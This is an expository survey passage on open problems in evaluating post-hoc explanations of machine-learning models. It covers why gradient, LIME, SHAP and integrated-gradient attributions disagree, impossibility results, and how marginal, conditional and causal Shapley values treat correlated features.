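# Open problems in evaluating explanations of machine-learning models: objective comparison, human concepts and dependent input features

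## What is an explanation of a model, and what could make it correct?

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, which may be the columns of a table (age, income, number of open bank accounts), the pixels of an image or the word tokens of a text. The output is usually a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Developers choose a general form for the function, with many adjustable parameters, and a training procedure sets the parameters so that the outputs fit past examples. When a function has millions of parameters, it can be accurate and yet no one, including its developers, may be able to tell why it produced a particular output for a given input. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply the reason.

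High accuracy can hide a model's reliance on irrelevant features. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and labelled 94% of unseen messages correctly. When they explained one of its predictions, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier relied on a quirk of the collection and would have performed poorly on text from elsewhere.

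Some researchers respond to opacity by building models that people can read, such as a shallow decision tree or a formula with a few terms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) calls this ante-hoc explainability. Post-hoc explainability means explaining an opaque model after it has been trained. The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes. A deep network is too complex to serve as its own explanation, so a post-hoc explanation has to simplify it and may misdescribe it. The claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs checking, according to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Its example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the words of its input. Some researchers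 treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on them.

Feature attribution, a very common form of post-hoc explanation, gives each input feature a number for its importance to an output. An explanation is local if it concerns one output and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, the coefficient βᵢ is a natural global attribution and the product βᵢxᵢ a reasonable local one, although Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the product implicitly compares xᵢ with 0. More complicated models have no such numbers to read off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that d features need d importance scores, but a single prediction cannot determine them, so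 infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Each attribution method adds a principle for choosing among them.

### Five attribution methods

The method that needs the least computation is the gradient. For each feature it takes the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to image classifiers, using one backward pass through the network to compute the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and displaying the result as a heatmap, or saliency map. In effect, the method treats the network as linear near the input and reads off the coefficients. It fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive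 and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

Leaving one feature out avoids that trap by taking a large step. One replaces the feature with a baseline, a value or distribution that stands in for it when it is "removed", and records the change:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline).

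Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a removed feature needs a baseline value in its place. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) recounts how Zeiler and Fergus, in an early version for images, covered parts of a picture with a grey patch and tracked the probability of the correct class. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure (such as one prediction or the error over a dataset), and how they condense the effects into a score per feature.

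Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a repair for the plain gradient. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, collects the gradient all the way along, and multiplies its average by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x correctly receives an attribution of ½ × 2 = 1. In general, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They suggest a black image as the baseline for images. The integral can be approximated with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

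LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the vicinity of a single input. It begins by dividing the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A string of ones and zeros, z′, records which parts are present. LIME then switches off random selections of parts, deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the original model on each altered input z. Every result gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), which shrinks as the distance D from the original input grows; σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

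Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity, in practice a ceiling on the number of non-zero coefficients. The coefficients of g are the explanation. The choice of parts limits what it can express: a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" is, in Ribeiro and colleagues' own example, beyond the reach of any list of present and absent patches.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among players. Imagine a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work. Let the employees arrive one at a time, credit each with the rise in profit at the moment of arrival, and average over all possible orders of arrival. With d features in place of the employees, feature i receives

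φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee, whose version of the method is called SHAP, proved that among attributions that add up feature by feature, only this formula satisfies three conditions. The attributions plus a constant must sum to the model's output. A missing feature must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

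The proof assumes that v is given, but for a model someone has to choose it. Unlike a company, which can open with half its staff, a model needs a value for every feature. The value function v must therefore fix what the model outputs when only the features in S are known. The formula accepts value functions that set the unknown features to a fixed baseline, draw them independently of the known ones (a marginal value function), or draw them from their distribution given the known ones (a conditional value function).

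### A case without dispute

The function f = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 3 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Its partial derivatives are 2 and 1. Leaving out x₁, by setting it to 0, lowers the output by 2, and leaving out x₂ lowers it by 1. Integrated gradients also gives (2, 1), because the slopes are constant along the path from the baseline to the input and each feature changes by 1.

For the Shapley value, let v(S) be the output when the features outside S are set to zero. Then v is 0 with no features, 2 with x₁ alone, 1 with x₂ alone and 3 with both. x₁ adds 2 and x₂ adds 1 whichever enters first, so averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2 and 1. LIME also recovers 2 and 1, provided it samples enough combinations and is allowed at least two coefficients.

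The methods agree in this example because the function is linear, the features do not interact, and the baseline is fixed in advance. The gradient matches the other methods partly because of the input chosen. At (3, 1), it would still give (2, 1) because it measures a rate of change, while the other methods, including LIME, would give (6, 1).

### Model, data or world

The pair (2, 1) describes a formula, but people who ask for an explanation often want to know about something else, such as the data. Suppose the dataset behind f has a third column, x₃, which always equals x₁. An explanation of the model should give x₃ a score of zero, because f doesn't use it. But x₃ carries exactly as much information about the target as x₁ does, so it is hard to see why an explanation of the data should credit x₁ and not x₃.

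Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on who is asking. An applicant turned down by a bank needs to know which features the bank's model responded to, and what to change. A biologist might train a model to predict from gene activity how a patient's leukaemia will respond to a drug. The biologist has no interest in that particular model, since many others might have predicted equally well, and wants all the informative genes listed for further testing.

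A correct explanation of a model need not describe causes in the world. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"* (2021) illustrates this with a two-variable causal graph in which Y causes X and someone trains a model to predict Y from X. A reader may wrongly infer from X's importance score that X influences Y. For example, a model may sensibly use sneezing to diagnose flu, and an attribution may correctly show this, but suppressing the sneeze will not cure the flu. The two are easy to confuse because some attribution methods do involve interventions. Chen, Covert and colleagues note that these interventions change only the numbers fed to the model, not what those numbers measure.

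*From Correlation to Causation* (2022) orders the targets of explanation from the model to the dataset to the population behind it, with trustworthy explanations harder to obtain at each step. Some researchers hold that an explanation of the process that generated the data can also serve as ground truth (the known correct explanation) for the model. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) does not go as far as endorsing this view, and the newsgroup classifier shows why one should not. A correct explanation of that classifier has to mention "Posting", which a correct account of how Christian and atheist writing differ would leave out.

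Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and say it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions. That seems right for many disputes, but not all. If the question is which inputs the output of f depends on, an attribution that gives credit to x₃ is wrong.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

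When an explanation is meant to describe the model, it should be judged on faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a second network, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to accompany each prediction. The text may read well, but nothing ties it to how the first network arrived at its output. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and think this may be the worst combination. People cannot detect unfaithfulness just by inspecting an explanation, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation.

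Usefulness is different from both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though every heatmap is wrong about which words mattered.

In *The XAI alignment problem*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) object to plausibility as a goal even when the explanation is faithful. People expect a reasonable decision to come with a reasonable explanation, so an explanation that looks good whether or not the model is right gives them no warning of a mistake. Jin and colleagues would rather have plausibility rise and fall with the quality of the decision. The imaginary heatmap would pass that test, so they require faithfulness as a separate condition.

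It is less clear how faithful an explanation must be. Every post-hoc explanation leaves something out, so there is always some input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness to be judged by degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found little consensus on how to evaluate interpretability and sorted possible tests by how much they involve people.

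Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead computes a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of features an explanation uses. It costs less than experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once such experiments have validated the stand-in. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay participants a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the output to be different. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether explanations help experts do their real work better, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing this improvement with how much explanations by other humans would have helped, which is a demanding baseline.

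The levels are not ordered by how well they measure faithfulness. Asking people to pick the better-looking explanation measures plausibility, and success at real work measures usefulness, as the punctuation heatmap shows. Forward simulation comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since an explanation that misdescribes the model should lead participants to wrong predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which of the easier-to-run measures predict success in real applications.

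Three problems make explanations hard to judge. First, there is no agreed measure of which of two explanations is better, because outside specially built cases nobody has the correct one to compare them with. Second, the units of an explanation (pixels, tokens, table columns) often mean little to people. Longo and colleagues observe that when a heatmap marks the teeth in a photograph as the reason for the label "young adult", the viewer still has to guess whether it was their whiteness or the smile. Third, when features correlate with one another, or share a common cause (a confounder) with the target, it is unclear how much credit each feature should get.

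## Why do explanation methods disagree?

The attribution methods agreed on 2x₁ + x₂, but a slightly different function separates them. Suppose a mortgage applicant has two savings accounts, and x₁ and x₂ are their balances as multiples of the deposit she needs. The share of the deposit she can cover is

f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1).

Each account holds one full deposit, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. The baseline is two empty accounts, (0, 0), where the output is 0.

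The gradient is (0, 0), because f is flat wherever the balances add up to more than 1. Leaving out one account also gives (0, 0), since the other still covers the deposit. For the Shapley value, v is 0 with no accounts and 1 with either or both. Whichever account enters first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives (½, ½). Integrated gradients follows the points (α, α) from the baseline to the input. Both partial derivatives are 1 until α reaches ½, when the balances together cover the deposit, and 0 after that. Each derivative averages ½ and each balance changes by 1, which again gives (½, ½).

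All of these results are calculated correctly, but they answer different questions. The gradient correctly shows that nothing will change if the applicant withdraws a little from the first account, and leave-one-out correctly shows that she can empty it. If two relatives own the accounts and want to share the credit for the deposit, half each is a sensible split, whereas (0, 0) would leave the whole deposit unaccounted for. It is a mistake to read (0, 0) as proof that savings don't matter, or (½, ½) as a warning that emptying one account would cost half the deposit.

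LIME can give any value in between, depending on the width σ of its neighbourhood. If its linear model includes a constant term and is fitted to all four combinations of present and absent accounts, weighted by straight-line distance, each account gets a coefficient of t/(1 + t), where t = exp(−1/σ²). This coefficient is almost 0 for a very narrow neighbourhood, 0.27 for σ = 1 and almost ½ for a very wide one.

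### How often it happens, and what people do about it

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how common such conflicts are in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction and 21 often see the methods disagree. Of the 25, 24 said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. They instead compare the top features, their order and the signs of their scores.

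Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both explanations, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has the same position and sign. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal lists debt (+) then income (−), and another lists income (−) then debt (+). At k = 2, feature and sign agreement are 1, while rank and signed rank agreement are 0.

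The experiments compared six methods: LIME; KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighted regression; the gradient; gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value; integrated gradients; and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the methods in one of these two pairs disagreed strongly with those in the other. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, which has twenty features, and worse still on news text, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1.

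The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on images. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues then showed another 25 people, from universities and companies, pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two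 used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's much-quoted figure of 86% who rely on arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do is the first two groups combined, or 12 of the 14.

### Baselines and interactions

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the COMPAS result and looked for its cause in simulated data, where they knew each feature's true effect. In one simulation the target was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, with X₂ averaging 2. If X₂ is exactly 2 and a network has learned the formula perfectly, the gradient for X₂ is 1. Integrated gradients gives X₂ a score of 2 when the baseline is zero and 0 when the baseline is the average. The choice of baseline can therefore put the same feature at the top of the ranking or remove it from the ranking.

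Koenen and Wright next trained networks on twelve features and correlated each method's attributions with the true effects over 1,000 test cases, repeating this 200 times. When numerical features were rescaled to an average of zero, most methods that measure contributions relative to a baseline agreed and correlated well with the true effects, though gradient × input did less well on non-linear effects. For the gradient and SmoothGrad, correlations on numerical features were scattered around zero. But when the task was to pick out the ten features that mattered from a set of twenty, the gradient was almost perfect on linear effects, and integrated gradients with an average baseline did clearly worse. The gradient measures a feature's slope, which shows whether the model uses the feature even when its value contributes nothing.

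They conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. This is too general, because their simulated data had no interactions or correlated features, which are the other likely causes. In the savings example, the methods disagree even though the gradient uses no baseline and the others all use the same one.

Interactions between features cause that disagreement. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of treating interactions. A feature's pure effect is what it adds to the baseline on its own, its full effect is what is lost when it is removed from the complete input, and its partial effect is the Shapley value. For the savings accounts, these are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (½, ½). Herbinger and colleagues prove that if methods fill in missing features in the same way, differences like these consist entirely of interaction terms. They also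 trace disagreement to methods filling in missing features differently, which matters when features correlate.

One way to make the methods agree is to divide the data into regions where interactions are weak. In a model containing the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the pure effect of x₁ averages out to zero, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Among cases with x₂ = 1, both effects are 3x₁. The methods then agree, but they now compare each case with others in its region instead of with the whole dataset.

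### One kind of approximation, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight explanation methods each find the linear function g that best approximates the model f over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in the loss, which measures how far g is from f by comparing either their outputs or their slopes.

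| Method | Neighbourhood of the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random noise added | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Random noise added | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, nearer inputs weighted more | Outputs |
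| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Leave-one-out | Features switched one at a time | Outputs |

In the savings-account example, the model's output is constant close to (1, 1), so its gradient there is (0, 0). But along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the best-fitting constant slopes are ½ for each input.

Their "no free lunch" theorem limits how accurate an explanation can be across all inputs. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function of the permitted simple kind can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error reaches at least d. With balances between 0 and 1, the best linear approximation to min(x₁ + x₂, 1) is ¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is off by ¼ at each corner, so d = ¼ if error means absolute difference. The constant function 1 is exactly right near (1, 1) but off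 by 1 at (0, 0). If f is linear, d is 0 and the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that is accurate everywhere.

Han and colleagues choose among methods by requiring that a method recover f when f is linear. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficients, while the other five methods return each coefficient times the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three, or modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input. This criterion does not seem entirely neutral, because someone who wants to know how much a feature contributed, rather than how steeply the output responds to it, needs the product of the coefficient and the value.

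In their experiments on life-expectancy data, which methods best identified unimportant features depended on the neighbourhood. When they set the features that an explanation ranked lowest to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise to those features instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Tests of explanations, like the explanations themselves, can therefore disagree because they use different neighbourhoods.

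### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. In their setup, a user sees the attribution for one feature and must decide which of two descriptions fits the model's output as that feature varies within a distance δ of its current value. For example, an applicant wondering what to change would want to know whether the output rises or falls, while someone checking whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray would want to know whether the output changes or stays the same.

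The theorem covers methods that are complete (the attributions sum to the output minus the average baseline output) and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

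Under these assumptions, any rule for deciding from the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. Both are worst-case values over all models in the class. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which already reaches the limit.

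The proof changes the function's shape while keeping its values at the baseline and the input fixed. Suppose a model has one feature, with value 1 and baseline 0. The function f(x) = x is rising at 1. The function h(x), defined as 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x beyond, climbs to 1.5 and is falling at 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 for both. Raising x slightly from 1 increases f and decreases h, but a user can't tell from the attribution which function the model computes. Linearity extends the construction to many features.

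Attributions may be more reliable for trained networks than for h, which is a worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions against the effects of changing individual features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, at least for this use of attributions.

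The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, which isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. But *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient at one point does not usefully narrow down the possible models unless one also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP becomes informative for decision trees if one knows that they are shallow.

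One can also simply ask the model. If the output can change by at most L times the change in a feature, then trying n random values within δ detects an effect of size ε with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and for ten Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries.

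Later papers often misstate these results. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. But SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's two requirements, and the theorem would hold even if only one method existed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the results as purely negative, which overlooks the guarantees for gradients and repeated queries.

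### Wrong answers or different questions

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, regard disagreement as a reason to find the better explanation and discard the rest. In their example, a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP gives body mass index (BMI) a negative score, while integrated gradients gives it a positive one. These scores need not contradict each other, because the two methods may compare the patient's BMI with different baselines. If predicted risk rises with BMI, a BMI of 25 raises the risk compared with a baseline of 0 and lowers it compared with a group average of 32. Both statements would be true, but few doctors would want the comparison with 0, since nobody has that BMI.

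Ranking explanations requires a criterion, and Rawal and colleagues favor explanations that identify the features most predictive of the model's output. This is a reasonable aim, but it is one of several, and their ranking holds only for people who share it.

Most disagreement between methods seems better explained by unstated differences in the questions they answer. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so sampling noise can explain little of the disagreement they found. The pairs of methods that agreed on COMPAS are also the pairs that Han and colleagues' account groups together. The gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise shrinks, and gradient × input is the limit of integrated gradients as the path shortens.

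This does not make every explanation acceptable. A method can fail at its own task, as LIME does when it fits too few samples. More often, people use a correct number for the wrong purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Values near zero do not support that inference. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) points out that a dishonest practitioner can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look acceptable.

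Agreement between explanation methods is not a sign that they are correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that explanations that agree closely can all be wrong. For example, the gradient and leave-one-out both give (0, 0), which would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the applicant needs no savings. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. This may be convenient, but it gives no reason to believe any of the methods.

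Some of the questions can be answered by experiment. For example, setting an account's balance to 0 and running the model shows whether the applicant can empty that account. No such experiment can confirm that each account should get half the credit. The split (½, ½) is justified only if one accepts the conditions that lead to it, such as treating the two accounts alike.

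## What happens to attributions when input features are correlated?

An applicant could easily have money in one savings account and nothing in the other, so it makes sense to ask what a model outputs for her. But many features cannot vary separately. A person's age determines their stage of life, and large houses tend to have many rooms. With features like these, an attribution depends heavily on what the method substitutes for a missing feature.

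### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

A Shapley value depends on how its value function v(S) fills in the features outside S. The marginal value function keeps the known features at their actual values, draws the rest from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the model's outputs. (Many papers call this version interventional.) The conditional value function draws the rest only from cases in which the known features have these same values. In symbols, with R for the remaining features and E for an average:

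marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], with X_R independent of x_S

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose the model is f = x₁, and the dataset has a second feature, x₂, that the model never uses. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
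| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two functions differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal function then draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. The conditional function draws it from cases with x₂ = 1, where it averages 0.9.

If x₁ enters first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing, whichever function one uses. If x₂ enters first, the marginal function gives it 0 and leaves 1 for x₁, while the conditional function gives it 0.9 and leaves 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives

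marginal: x₁ gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and x₂ gets (0 + 0)/2 = 0

conditional: x₁ gets (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 and x₂ gets (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45.

The general rule behind the 0.45 appears in a study of malware detectors. When a model uses only one of two features, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that the unused feature's conditional Shapley value is

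½ × (average output given the unused feature's value − overall average output).

This quantity depends on the data as well as the model. If the correlation were −0.9 instead of 0.9, x₂ would receive an attribution of −0.45 at the same input, although the model and its output would be the same. Mohseni and colleagues point out that a feature the model doesn't use can therefore count as evidence for malware in one collection of files and against it in another.

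### The case for each value function

Someone who wants to know what the model uses has good reason to reject the 0.45, because changing x₂ does not change the output. *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) treats relevance as a causal question. This leads to the marginal version, because changing the x₂ given to the model does not change the x₁ it receives, even if the two quantities affect each other in the world.

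Marginal values require the model's output for inputs that rarely or never occur. In the example, the marginal function holds x₁ at 1 and draws x₂ without regard to x₁, so about 16% of the draws fall below −1. Among real cases with x₁ = 1, only about seven in a million have x₂ below −1. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example from loan decisions, using a table in which each age belongs to exactly one life stage. To explain why a 35-year-old was refused, a marginal method keeps her age and may take the other columns from a 63-year-old, so the model scores a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Training data do not constrain the model's output on such off-distribution inputs, so the resulting attribution can be misleading.

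Conditional values avoid these inputs if the conditional distributions are known. In practice, the distributions have to be estimated for every subset of features that the calculation uses, and 20 features have about a million subsets. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) developed ways to estimate them for dependent features, but Lee and colleagues note that any error in the estimates directly affects the attributions.

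The uniqueness proof cannot determine which attribution is right, because different value functions yield different Shapley values for the same prediction, as Sundararajan and Najmi showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020). Chen, Janizek and colleagues distinguish between being true to the model and being true to the data. In the example, the marginal attribution (1, 0) is true to the model because it describes what the model uses. The conditional attribution (0.55, 0.45) is true to the data because it describes how much an observer can learn about the output from each feature, and x₂ is quite informative.

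Mohseni and colleagues object that a malware analyst wants neither of these, but wants to know whether the detector has learned malicious behaviour or some quirk of the dataset. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a SHAP plot, but answering the analyst's question requires knowledge about malware that no value function contains. Marginal values can at least show that the detector responds to a suspicious feature, and the analyst can then investigate why.

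### When the dataset contains copies

Redundant features widen the difference between the conditional and marginal value functions. Suppose that m features carry the same information and the model uses only one of them. In each order, the conditional function gives all the credit to the first of these features to enter, because the others add no information. Each is first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit. A feature that would score 1 on its own scores ½ if the dataset contains one copy of it and 0.1 if it contains nine, although the model has not changed. The marginal function would still give the used feature 1 and the copies 0.

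Features that nearly duplicate each other are common in malware detection. Mohseni and colleagues studied detectors that examine a Windows program without running it, using features such as how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, and which text strings the file contains. Compressing or encrypting a program to hide its contents changes all of these features together. In two of the study's three datasets, the byte counts, randomness measures and strings formed a correlated cluster.

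To test the 1/m rule, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of features to the EMBER-2018 malware dataset and trained a detector with LightGBM, a program that builds a model from many small decision trees. With 20 features and one copy of each, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06. This is a 49.5% drop, compared with the 50% that the rule predicts. The detector's accuracy did not fall.

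The match is less impressive than it looks, because the rule concerns a model that ignores the copies. Mohseni and colleagues describe their detectors as fixed, but they also say that the trees split on some of the copies, which suggests that they retrained the detectors on the enlarged data. If a model uses both versions of a feature, even a method that is true to the model should divide the credit between them. As the number of copies rose to 100, the originals' loss in LightGBM levelled off at 40–50% instead of approaching 100%, which Mohseni and colleagues attribute to the trees hardly ever splitting on the additional copies. The scores seem to have followed what the retrained models used, so the experiment is better evidence of how copies change a model than of how conditional values treat an unchanged one.

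With XGBoost, another program of the same type, the results were erratic. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit, while others briefly gained. When XGBoost builds a tree, it must select between identical columns, and nothing in the data favours one over another.

### What causal Shapley values need

Heskes and colleagues (2020) proposed causal Shapley values, which use a third value function. This function sets the known features to their values by intervention and calculates how the other features would change as a result. This requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which.

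In the example f = x₁ with a correlation of 0.9, the causal Shapley values depend on why the features are correlated. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 raises the average of x₁ to 0.9, and the values are (0.55, 0.45), the same as the conditional ones. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the values are (1, 0), the same as the marginal ones. They are also (1, 0) if a third variable causes both features and neither affects the other.

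All three graphs can produce identical data, so observational data alone cannot show which result is right. To decide, one has to know the direction of causation between the features and whether they have hidden common causes. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, likewise note that causal attributions need assumptions or structural information beyond the observed distribution. An experiment that changes x₂ in the world and measures x₁ could supply this knowledge, but few people who train models on existing tables can run one.

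Where the causal graph is available, causal values can credit features that affect the model's output indirectly without crediting those that are merely correlated with the features the model uses. If x₂ is a person's training and x₁ is a test score that the training improves, a model that uses only the score still responds indirectly to the training. Marginal values give the training no credit for this effect. Conditional values do, but they would give just as much credit to a second test score that merely reflects the same ability.

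### Permutation importance

The same problem affects permutation importance, a popular global method. It shuffles one column of the dataset, so that each row receives another row's value for that feature, and measures how much the model's error rises. If the error hardly changes, the feature gets a low importance score.

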